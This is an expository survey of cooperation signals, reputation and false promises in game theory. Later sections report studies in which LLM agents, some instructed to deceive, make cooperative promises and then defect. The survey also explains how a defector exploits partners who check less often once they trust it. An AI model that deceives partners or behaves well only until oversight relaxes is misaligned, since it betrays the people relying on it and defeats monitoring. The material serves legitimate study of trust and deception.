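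Researchers at LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory, ran an experiment with 372 students in which signaling cooperation had the same price for everyone. The students played five rounds of a public goods game and could choose a group whose members wasted money to signal that they would contribute. Cooperative students were willing to waste part of their money this way, and they contributed more to the common pool. Since the students chose their own groups, the price may have worked mainly by sorting cooperative students into the same group.

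If cooperators and deceivers can both easily send a signal, it doesn't help Roberto tell them apart, and he has to rely on how common cooperators are. He gets 7 by working with a cooperator, 5 by working with a deceiver, and 6 if both partners slack. Trusting everyone who sends the signal is therefore worthwhile as long as more than half of them are honest. Deceivers can benefit from a signal only while enough honest agents use it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the harmless scarlet kingsnake, which has stripes like those of the venomous coral snake. The kingsnake's stripes keep predators away only as long as coral snakes are common enough that predators do well to avoid both.

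### The secret handshake

A free signal can also work for a while simply because defectors have not started to send it. To study this, theorists look at whole populations in which successful strategies spread, whether because animals that use them leave more offspring or because people or programs copy whoever earns the most. The usual model is called replicator dynamics:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄).

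Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ is the average payoff of those who use it, and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy spreads if it has a higher payoff than the average and declines if it has a lower one. The change is faster when the gap is larger.

If every agent in a population slacks, each gets 6. A lone hard worker gets 5, so its strategy dies out. Slacking is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once almost everyone uses it, selection removes any rare alternative. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought this concept into wide use in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

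The economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) how a signal that takes no effort to send can break this stability. Suppose a few agents send a new signal, work hard with anyone else who sends it, and slack with everybody else. Robson called such a signal a secret handshake. These agents get 6 when they meet ordinary slackers and 7 when they meet one another. If they make up a tenth of the population, they average 6.1, while the slackers get 6 and the population averages 6.01. By the formula, their share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.009 per unit of time, and the growth accelerates as they meet one another more often. The signal works without any prior meaning, as long as nobody else sends it.

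Eventually a mimic appears, which sends the handshake and then slacks with everyone. If handshakers make up a share h of the population and mimics a share m, handshakers average 6 + h − m and mimics average 6 + 2h, so mimics do better whatever the shares are. When the population is half handshakers and half mimics, for example, handshakers average 6 and mimics 7. The handshakers die out, leaving a population of slackers, many of whom still send the now uninformative signal. Robson concluded that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the population can reach the better outcome "temporarily but not permanently".

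The handshake is much safer in the stag hunt. In a population of rabbit hunters, handshakers get 9 by hunting stag with one another, while a mimic that hunts rabbits gets only 8 from them. Mimics therefore do worse than handshakers when mimics are rare. They do better if they make up more than an eighth of those who send the signal, because a handshaker who hunts stag with a mimic gets nothing. Calliope faced the same threshold when she had to be 7/8 sure of Artemis. Robson showed more generally that handshakers can overturn any stable outcome if the game has another stable outcome with a higher payoff.

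Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can also return after mimics take over. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, pointed out that a new group of cooperators can then invade with a different handshake, which a new mimic can copy in turn. In their model, where using the handshake reduces an agent's payoff, the population cycles between cooperation and defection. They calculated that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare, but the published version of the paper states only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time.

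In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. It did best when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection and when there was little to gain from defecting alone. In some cases, though, a larger gain from defecting alone led to more cooperation, which surprised the researchers.

### What keeps cooperation going despite mimics

If cooperators survive by changing their handshake, having many signals to choose from should help them. In a model of a finite population, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, found that cooperative strategies did better as the number of signals increased. The signals have no meaning at first, but agents come to respond differently to each. One likely reason for the result is that a new defector has to send the right signal before it can exploit anyone. If it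 picks at random, it has a one-in-two chance with two signals and a one-in-twenty chance with twenty. Cooperators also have more unused signals to move to after defectors copy the old one.

The physicist Mohammad Salahshour examined why unused signals are valuable in *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* (2019). Because agents rarely encounter a rare signal, a rule of cooperating with anyone who sends it barely reduces their payoff and can spread. Agents then benefit from sending the signal, because others cooperate with them even if they don't cooperate in return. As more agents send it, cooperating with them reduces payoffs more, and rules that respond to it by defecting take over. By then other signals have become rare, and the process can start again with one of them.

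Abolhasani and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this model with 1,800 agents and 100 signals. Sending a signal reduced the sender's payoff by a fixed amount between 0 and 0.5, depending on the signal. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A partner's cooperation therefore raised a cooperator's payoff by 3 and a defector's by 4, so a deduction of at most 0.5 could not deter either from signalling. How common a signal became depended mostly on how much its senders currently gained from the cooperation it brought, after the deduction.

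Cooperation survived in these simulations, but defection was more common. In the most common kind of encounter, one agent cooperated while the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. When Abolhasani and colleagues ran the same process on a stag hunt, almost everyone cooperated, and the population settled on a few signals that took little to send. Agents had no reason to keep changing signals because exploiting a cooperator gave a lower payoff than cooperating with it.

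Cooperators can also survive by dealing mostly with one another. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, modelled four kinds of agent:

| Type | Signals cooperation? | What it then does | Pays a reasoning cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | yes | always cooperates | no |
| Conditional cooperator | yes | cooperates only with those who signal | yes |
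| Strategic defector | yes | always defects | yes |
| Unconditional defector | no | always defects | no |

Sending the signal doesn't lower an agent's payoff, but the reasoning that the two types in the middle need for their strategies can. When any agent could meet any other and selection was strong, cooperation collapsed. Strategic defectors took over if reasoning had no effect on payoffs, and open defectors took over if it lowered them slightly. The second result makes sense because once there is nobody left to deceive, a strategic defector's reasoning lowers its payoff without gaining it anything.

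The result changed when Song and colleagues placed the agents on a square grid, where each one could play with and copy only its four neighbours. Cooperators could then form clusters and play mostly with each other. In one set of simulations, the payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.2 for deceiving a cooperator, and 0 for mutual defection. When the reasoning cost was below about 0.14, conditional cooperators survived alongside both kinds of defector. Between about 0.16 and 0.26, the strategic defectors died out while both kinds of cooperator survived. Above about 0.26, open defectors dominated.

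A cost of 0.2 is far too small to deter a single lie that earns 1.2. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, the cost only replaces deceptive defectors with open ones. On the grid, it is enough to eliminate the deceivers because they soon run out of neighbours to exploit.

A follow-up, *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), allowed all eight combinations of signal and response and let agents occasionally switch to a random strategy. On the grid, cooperation was highest when they did so in about one update in a thousand. A little random switching broke up settled blocks of defectors and gave cooperators room to form clusters, but much more of it broke up the cooperators as well. In a population without neighbourhoods, random switching hardly helped.

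A defector can also lie about its past conduct if others have to take its word for it. In a grid model by Hartvigsen (2026), each agent reports its own last move, and some agents copy the move their opponent reports. A defector can therefore pose as a cooperator by misreporting its last move. Mixed populations moved toward truthful cooperation if agents told the truth at least 75% of the time, but not if they did so less than 70% of the time. Reports of past conduct can apparently support cooperation even when a fair number of them are false.

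### Instructed deceivers among language-model agents

The agents in these models follow fixed rules, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to payoffs from games between LLM agents, which wrote their own messages. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. Each had one of three personas, which its opponents could not see. The benevolent persona cared about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend its score if the opponent exploited it. The deceptive persona cared more about its own payoff and could consider misleading its opponent. The neutral persona tried to maximize its payoff.

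The two-player game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pairing of personas played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In games with messages, an agent could write one sentence after choosing its action, and its partner read it before the next round. The agents did not know that a game would end after 30 rounds, or which of their partner's moves the program had flipped.

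The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. They promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated, so a promise from them was, if anything, weak evidence that they would defect. The researchers also measured how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next action, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A message from a benevolent or neutral agent reduced uncertainty by about half a bit, and one from a deceptive agent by 0.02 bits.

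Honest agents made good use of the messages. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. Forgiving a partner is less risky if its messages help to show whether a defection was an accident. Each persona earned the following average payoffs per round:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
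|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive agent earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent agent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A deceptive agent earned slightly more than its neutral victim, 1.69 to 1.55, but neutral agents earned 2.33 with one another, more than the deceiver earned with any partner. If the three personas start with equal shares of the population, benevolent agents average 1.97, neutral agents 1.91 and deceptive agents 1.59, for an overall average of 1.82. By the replicator formula, the deceivers' share initially shrinks by about 0.08 per unit of time, while the other two shares grow.

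To allow for chance, the researchers resampled their games 2,000 times and repeated the calculation. Without messages, a population of only deceivers was stable in 26% of the samples and a population of only neutral agents in 86%, since both can be stable in the same sample. With messages, deceivers always died out, and the most common result was a population of benevolent agents, which was stable in 70% of the samples. No population of agents evolved in the experiment itself. The calculation assumes that agents meet at random and that each persona keeps earning what it earned in these games.

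The four-player game had a very different result. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. Those who harvested split the available apples equally, and those who cleaned got nothing. Waste rose by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so the group needed two cleaners a round to keep it from building up. Too much waste reduced the supply of apples and could eventually end it. The researchers placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent or three neutral ones:

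| Others in the group | Messages | Deceiver's payoff per round | Each other agent's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 benevolent | no | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| 3 benevolent | yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| 3 neutral | no | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| 3 neutral | yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. Messages nearly doubled its payoff among benevolent agents, while each of the others lost about a third of theirs. The group total still rose because the others cleaned more. Each of them cleaned in about 62% of rounds without messages (just under two cleaners a round) and in between 71% and 78% with messages (slightly more than two). The group therefore had more apples, but the deceiver took most of them, so anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that communication had helped.

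Messages did not help every selfish newcomer. A neutral agent among three benevolent ones earned 4.03 without messages and 1.50 with them. The group total also fell, from 9.19 to 8.67, because the agents cleaned so much that they left apples unharvested.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games to whether a victim can withhold cooperation from the deceiver alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the partner that deceived it and can still cooperate with others. In the four-player game, an agent that stops cleaning hurts everyone, including itself. It can reduce the deceiver's share by harvesting too, but if nobody cleans, waste can go from harmless to ruinous in about eleven rounds.

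The researchers also suggest that public messages let the deceiver escape blame, because no single agent is responsible for calling out a lie. This probably matters less, because each agent received a record of who had harvested and who had cleaned in recent rounds. The others could see what the deceiver was doing but could not exclude it. But the two games also differ in other ways, such as the number of players and how they earn payoffs. Letting agents bar someone from the harvest in the four-player game would directly test whether exclusion matters.

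The personas limit what the experiment can show about deception in practice. The deceptive agents lied after an instruction that invited them to, so the 84% figure does not show how often LLM agents deceive without one. The same instruction also made them more selfish, so the effect of lying is hard to separate from the effect of greed. The benevolent agents chose to cooperate only 33% of the time even with messages, which helps explain why they earned 1.90 with one another, when full cooperation would have earned them 3. Other models might behave quite differently in any of these roles.

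The deceptive agents were also rather crude, promising cooperation in most rounds and defecting in most rounds, so an opponent could learn within a few rounds to ignore their promises. The two-player result is therefore weak evidence about a deceiver that keeps its promises until defecting is worthwhile.

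## How an agent earns trust before it defects

An agent that plans to defect can also earn trust by cooperating first. Suppose Susan works hard in four small ventures so that Roberto will trust her in a large fifth one, where she plans to slack. Her work in the first four is real and benefits Roberto, but it falsely signals what she will do in the fifth. Unlike the deceptive LLM agents described earlier, she gives her partner no early warning.

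### Friends and enemies

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied how one agent decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In his models, an agent can show that it is reliable only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on repeated persuasion, summarises the setting as a sender advising a receiver over a fixed number of rounds. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite.

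In a single round, advice from a known enemy carries no information, because the only equilibrium between opponents is babbling. Over several rounds, even an enemy may tell the truth, because accurate advice makes it look like a friend and the receiver will then act on its later advice. A spy who wants to plant one decisive lie may first have to pass on a lot of true information. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, a study of reputation in politics, describe such partnerships as lasting "until someone cashes in".

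In Sobel's theory, an enemy's advice is as useful to the receiver as a friend's until the enemy defects. The theory therefore helps explain why people can work together for years without a binding contract.

### When defecting becomes worthwhile

To make it easier to work out when Susan will exploit Roberto's trust by slacking, we subtract 6 from each of her payoffs, which makes her payoff 0 when both slack. She then gets 1 if both work, 2 if only Roberto works, and −1 if only she works. We assume Roberto works until Susan first slacks, then never works again.

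Let W be what it is worth to Susan to begin the next venture with Roberto's trust, assuming that she then does whatever is best for her. Let δ be her discount factor, the present value of a payoff of 1 that comes one venture later. A δ of 0.9 might mean that there is a one-in-ten chance of the partnership ending first. If she works now, she gets 1 + δW. If she slacks, she gets 2 and nothing afterwards. She therefore keeps working as long as

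2 − 1 < δW,

or in words, as long as the gain from defecting now is less than the discounted value of staying trusted. If the ventures never change and she always works, W is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ), and the condition holds whenever δ is above ½.

W also includes anything Susan expects to gain by slacking later, so the prospect of a large betrayal gives her a reason to behave well beforehand. Suppose the fifth of five ventures has stakes ten times as high as the others, and δ is 0.9:

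| Venture | Stakes | Gain from slacking now | Discounted value of staying trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Susan works four times and then slacks. At the outset, this plan is worth 16.6 to her, compared with 10.0 for always working and 2 for slacking immediately. Roberto gains 1 from each small venture and loses 10 on the large one.

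Roberto may have been reasonable to trust her. Suppose he began with a 60% belief that she was a genuine cooperator. He gains 10 from the large venture if she is and loses 10 if she isn't, so he should take part if he is more than 50% sure. But his four good experiences should not have made him surer, because a defector who could see the large venture coming would have behaved the same way. If instead half of all defectors were too impatient to wait and slacked earlier, four good ventures would raise his belief to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The same principle appears in a model by Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in which a kept promise makes observers more confident that an agent is honest because they thought an opportunist might well have broken it.

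If the large venture came first, Susan would slack in it, since the four small ones that followed would be worth less than 4 to her. Roberto would find her out immediately, but he would lose 10. Starting with small stakes limits what he loses to an impatient defector, but it also gives a patient one a reason to cooperate until the stakes are larger.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that people may want to start small for that reason. In the paper's model, an adviser reports the facts and a decision-maker, who may secretly be biased, chooses what to do. For instance, a manufacturer might recommend retail prices to a shop without knowing whether the shop shares its aims. If the possible bias is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for both sides starts with small decisions and moves to larger ones. A biased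 decision-maker then sometimes acts as an unbiased one would, to keep receiving accurate advice.

The adviser doesn't want to expose a biased decision-maker at the start, because useful communication would then end. Stakes grow at a rate that leaves the biased decision-maker indifferent between betraying now and waiting, so it sometimes betrays and sometimes waits. Each unbiased decision is therefore some evidence of good faith, unlike Susan's first four ventures.

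### Cooperating until near the end

Suppose Susan and Roberto know they will have exactly 1,000 ventures, all with the same stakes. Both should slack in the last one, since there is no later trust to protect. Nothing they do in the 999th can then change the last, so they should slack in the 999th too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier venture, back to the first. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found this conclusion disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least some time.

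They showed that a small doubt is enough to change it. Suppose Roberto thinks there is a probability q that Susan can only play tit for tat, which means working in the first venture and afterwards copying whatever he did last. A selfish Susan then has a reason to play tit for tat too. If she ever slacks after he has worked, she reveals that she is selfish, and both slack from then on. Slacking therefore earns her at most 2 in total. If she keeps playing tit for tat, Roberto has good reason to work when many ventures remain, because he risks losing only 1 when she finally slacks and might gain 1 in every venture until the end.

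Let a be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and b the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Kreps and colleagues proved that the selfish player is certain to imitate tit for tat while the number of rounds left is greater than

(2a − 4b + 2q) / q.

For Susan and Roberto, a is 2 and b is −1. If q is 10%, the formula gives 82, so a selfish Susan plays tit for tat for at least the first 918 of the 1,000 ventures. If q is 1%, it gives 802. This limit doesn't depend on the game's length, so in a long enough game she acts just like a real reciprocator for almost all of it.

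The limit is also very loose. In one example, where the opponent is certain to play tit for tat, the corresponding formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although a selfish player should defect only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appears to predict their behaviour well.

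Cooperation can continue even if nobody is deceived. Suppose Roberto knows that Susan is selfish, but she is not sure that he knows. She imitates tit for tat to try to deceive him, and he acts as if he were deceived because he also gains from the cooperation.

A smaller example from Salonen and Wiberg lets us follow the beliefs round by round. A board fills a post for five terms. One candidate is certain to be worth 0.5 a term to the board. The other is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows a rival one. The board thinks he has a one-in-three chance of sharing its preference, so it would hire the safe candidate if the post lasted only one term. If the riskier candidate secretly prefers the rival policy, he gets 3 a term for following it in office and 2 for following the board's. Out of office, he gets 1 for supporting the rival policy and 0 for supporting the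 board's.

Over five terms, the board hires him anyway. He follows its policy for the first three terms whatever he prefers, so the board's belief that he is loyal stays at one in three. In the fourth term, a disloyal candidate is equally likely to follow either policy. If he switches to his own, he gets 3 in that term and 1 in the last, when the board no longer hires him. If he keeps following the board's policy, its belief rises to one in two, and it is unsure enough to decide by coin toss whether to hire him for the last term. He then gets 2 in the fourth term and an average of 2 in the last, so either choice gives him a total of 4.

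By imitating a loyal candidate, the disloyal one raises his total from 7 to 10. The board can expect about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate, so it does better than if it knew he was disloyal. These results depend on the stakes being the same in every term. If the fifth term were as important as Susan's fifth venture, he would have much more to gain from waiting, and the board would have much more to lose.

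### Exploiting reputation scores

Online marketplaces summarise conduct in a score that strangers can use, which lets a fraudulent seller exploit each quantity in Susan's calculation. Kerr and Cohen (2009) showed in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* that sellers in a simulated marketplace could defeat several well-known reputation systems using only sequences of honest and dishonest sales.

An agent can build trust by being honest in small deals, then cheat in a large one. A seller who delivers 99 items worth $10 each, then takes $2,000 for the hundredth and never delivers it, still has a 99% success rate. Building that score may have cost the seller nothing, since every honest sale could have made a profit. A score weighted by value would fall to 33%, but only after the fraud. Buyers would be helped more by seeing, before they pay, that the seller's whole record covers only $990 of business.

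A seller can also exploit the delay before a score changes. If complaints take two weeks to appear, it might accept 50 orders for $100 each in that time and deliver none. It then gains $5,000 by defecting, although no single buyer risked more than $100.

The third method is to come back under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) studied a large population in which players meet at random and newcomers replace the fraction who leave each round. The payoffs are Susan and Roberto's, each reduced by 6. If players must keep their names, everyone can cooperate by treating newcomers well and punishing only those who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, return as a newcomer and collect 2 from a trusting partner every time.

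Cheating can be deterred by having newcomers cooperate with established players who defect against them, which is known as "paying dues". A veteran who cheats gains 1, but then gets −1 instead of 1 when it next meets a veteran under its new name. This arrangement is more robust than having everyone defect forever after a single defection, which would also deter cheating but would let one malicious player or one mistake end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population achieves substantially more cooperation than paying dues.

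Precautions against deception can burden honest newcomers. The paper describes an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 deceived the members for months. Afterwards, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers. An entry fee would also deter people from changing names, but it would keep out those who had little to gain from joining.

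Some sellers will pay to protect a good score. One eBay buyer told Friedman and Resnick that after a mix-up, the seller sent him more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The seller may have been honest, but a fraudulent one could keep complaints off its record in the same way.

### Trust as less frequent checking

So far Roberto has been able to see without effort whether Susan worked. In practice he might have to inspect the results, and he will probably inspect less often as he comes to trust her. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, define trust as this reduction in checking. They were interested in chatbots and virtual assistants, whose behavior is particularly hard for users to check.

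This model uses the same payoffs as the previous one, and each check of a partner's move reduces the checking agent's payoff by 0.25 by default. A trusting cooperator begins with tit for tat and checks every move. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates every round and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, checking reduces its payoff by about 3.7, compared with 12.5 for an ordinary tit-for-tat player.

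A trust-exploiting defector behaves like a trusting cooperator until it reaches the threshold, then defects in every round. Against a trusting cooperator, it can expect to defect successfully four times before a check catches it, so it earns 3 from the opening rounds and 8 from the defections. Cooperating for all 50 rounds would earn it 50, leaving out the cost of checks. But if its partner checked only one round in fifty after coming to trust it, the defector would earn about 64, more than it would by cooperating.

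Han and colleagues let these strategies compete with tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a population of 100, where agents tend to copy those who do better. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when a check reduced the checker's payoff by up to about 0.3. When they checked too rarely, tit for tat replaced them if the reduction was small, trust-exploiting defectors if it was intermediate, and unconditional defectors if it was large.

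Stakes and game length also mattered. In games of about 20 rounds with payoffs a thousand times larger, trust-exploiting defectors were by far the most common type, and trusting cooperators almost disappeared. A single betrayal was extremely profitable, and the game was too short for cooperation to make up for it. In longer games, trusting cooperators survived even at high stakes.

The model assumes that defectors have the same threshold as cooperators, which favours defectors because they know exactly when their partner stops checking. A real defector might have to guess, and Han and colleagues advise trusting agents not to reveal when they relax their checks. The model also assumes that a check always uncovers the truth, which favours cooperators.

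*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI systems and their developers. Users can always adopt a system, never adopt it, or adopt it with various amounts of checking. Developers build either safe systems, at an extra cost of 0.5 a round, or unsafe ones, for which they pay a penalty. A developer earns 4 a round when a user adopts its system. Users who check a system abandon it after the first of ten rounds if it is unsafe.

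If the penalty is only 0.1 and nobody checks, a developer earns 3.9 from an unsafe system and 3.5 from a safe one. If everybody checks, the unsafe system earns only 0.39 on average. If all users at least try the system, safety is more profitable once about 11% of them check. The rest can rely on that minority without paying for checks themselves.

This makes the safe outcome fragile when penalties are weak. Once all systems are safe, users who never check do best and others copy them, until so few are checking that unsafe systems become profitable again. In simulations with the 0.1 penalty, developers settled on safe systems when each check reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When a check reduced it by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When the reduction was 1, developers turned to unsafe systems and users stopped adopting them.

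The population can settle in three ways: safe systems that people widely use, unsafe systems that people avoid, and unsafe systems that people use anyway. The third outcome is stable when unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. When simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another, safe development survived under more burdensome checking, because random experimentation kept some users checking.

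Han and colleagues' results suggest that the most dangerous developer is one that behaves safely until users stop checking. The model omits this kind of developer. Its developers are either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so a user's first check reveals which kind a developer is. The 11% figure would probably be too low against a developer that turned unsafe once users stopped checking.

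### Apologies and compensation

A defector may try to win back a partner's trust by apologising, perhaps passing the defection off as an accident. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested what LLM agents do after they apologise. The study used four commercial models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and paired each with a copy of itself.

The game was a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and its partner got 10. The researchers told the agents how the first round had ended instead of having them play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and picked a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both chose an action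 for the next round. Some agents also received a description of an earlier round and of who had apologised after it. The experiment produced 8,160 pairs of decisions.

In a second experiment, with 480 pairs, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where the agent had been the only one to defect. The first two columns of percentages come from the first experiment and the rest from the second.

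| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Paid compensation | Payer then cooperated | Payer's partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the agent would cooperate, but its partner often defected anyway. Claude cooperated more often after apologising for its own defection (73%) than when it did not apologise (41%). After both agents had defected, however, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it did not (94%).

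Compensation seems to have reassured Gemini's partners. All eight that received it cooperated, compared with 4 of the 22 that received only an apology, even though Gemini cooperated every time. In pairs of Claude agents, both cooperated in 3 of 14 cases with compensation and 9 of 16 without. The agents chose whether to apologise and pay, so these comparisons cannot show what effect the apology or payment had.

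There is little reason to expect payments of this size to exclude defectors, as with other signals that cost everyone the same. Regaining a partner's trust saves a cooperator 4 penalty points and a defector 6, compared with another round of mutual defection in the standard game. If only the next round counts, Gemini's average payment of 5 is worthwhile for an agent that plans to defect again but not for one that plans to cooperate.

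Some agents proposed cooperation and then defected. In one exchange, a Mistral agent that had defected wrote that it regretted the imbalance and suggested cooperating in the next round, but both agents then defected. In another, a Claude agent apologised for its defection and proposed that both choose the cooperative option, while its partner's message mistakenly recommended the defecting option as a way to reduce both penalties. Each agent then did what the other had proposed, so the Claude agent defected and its partner cooperated. This outcome looks like a successful false signal only if the partner's message is ignored.

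Mistral produced the most consistent mismatch in the second experiment. In 30 cases where it had cooperated and its partner had defected, it apologised and offered to rebuild trust every time, then defected. In 21 of those cases, its partner cooperated and took the full penalty. Mistral's explanations had openly encouraged both agents to choose the defecting option, but described it in the language of cooperation. A partner could have predicted the defection by looking up the named option in the table of penalties, but would have expected cooperation if it relied on the friendly wording.

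## How often language-model agents break their promises

Language-model agents, like Charness's students, break promises much more often in some games than in others. The rates for language models are harder to interpret because researchers usually count every action that differs from an announcement, including actions that help everyone. To find out how often agents falsely signal cooperation, we need to know what they announced, what they did instead, and who gained.

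### Promises that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, which appeared in April 2026, Shi and colleagues tested nine models in six games, each played only once. Three of them, the diner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma and El Farol, offer a choice between two actions. In the other three, each agent picks a number from 0 to 5:

- In the fishing game, agents keep the fish they catch unless the group takes more than three per agent on average. In that case the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.
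- In the public goods game, agents give up to five tokens to a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally.
- In the weakest-link game, each agent gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort.

Each model played alone. It read a prompt listing its own announcement and those of the other agents, then chose an action. The researchers covered every distinct situation that could arise in groups of three, four and five, asked each model about each one five times, and took its most common answer. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of situations. Qwen3-30B did so least often (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2%). Group size made little difference.

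Many of these broken promises were sensible. In one fishing situation, an agent has announced a catch of two fish and two others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, they take ten fish, one more than the lake can sustain, and all get nothing. If the agent catches one fish instead of two, the total stays within the limit, so it gets one fish and the others get four each.

This is a win-win deviation, one of the four classes described earlier. The rates below show how often the models made each kind of deviation when the situation allowed it. Some situations allow several kinds, so the rates do not add up to 100%.

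| Class | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | gains | does not lose | catches fewer fish than announced and saves the lake | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | loses | announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not gain | gains | announces the expensive dish and orders the cheap one | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not gain | does not gain | announces a night at home, then goes and overcrowds the bar | 19.3% |

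Only selfish deviations closely resemble feigned cooperation. A win-win deviation may surprise the other agents, but it does not leave the group worse off, and an altruistic deviation is the opposite of a false promise to cooperate. Some sabotaging deviations may be failed attempts to exploit others. However, most sabotaging deviations happened in the fishing game and El Farol, where Shi and colleagues attribute them to apparent errors about the threshold.

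The overall rate of 56.6% therefore overstates how often the models feigned cooperation. The selfish rate of 38.4% understates it, apparently because it averages over games in which selfish deviations were rare. Most selfish deviations occurred in the diner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the diner's dilemma, half of the assigned announcements were for the expensive dish. GPT-5 ordered that dish every time, so it broke every promise to cooperate and kept every promise to defect. Its overall rate of broken promises was therefore an unremarkable 50%.

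The next table counts only promises to cooperate, meaning announcements of the cheap dish or of at least one token. Its figures are calculated from the rates Shi and colleagues give for each game and group size.

| Model | Promises of the cheap dish broken | Promises of tokens not kept in full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 of 12 | 100% |
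| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 of 12 | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 of 12 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 12 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 6 of 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 of 12 | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 12 | 44% |

On average, the models broke about three-quarters of their promises to order the cheap dish and two-thirds of their promises to contribute. The models differ much more in how often they broke these promises than in how often they broke announcements overall. Llama-3.3-70B was the most cooperative of the nine models in the diner's dilemma but had one of the worst records for keeping its word. It broke 15 of its 24 announcements, more than GPT-5 did, but in 12 of those 15 cases it had announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

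### What the assigned promises can show

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks a promise it did not choose would probably also break one of its own. But such a model seems at least as likely to keep its own promises, since people may feel less bound by a promise that somebody else made for them. Also, no partner relied on these promises, because the other agents existed only as a line in the prompt.

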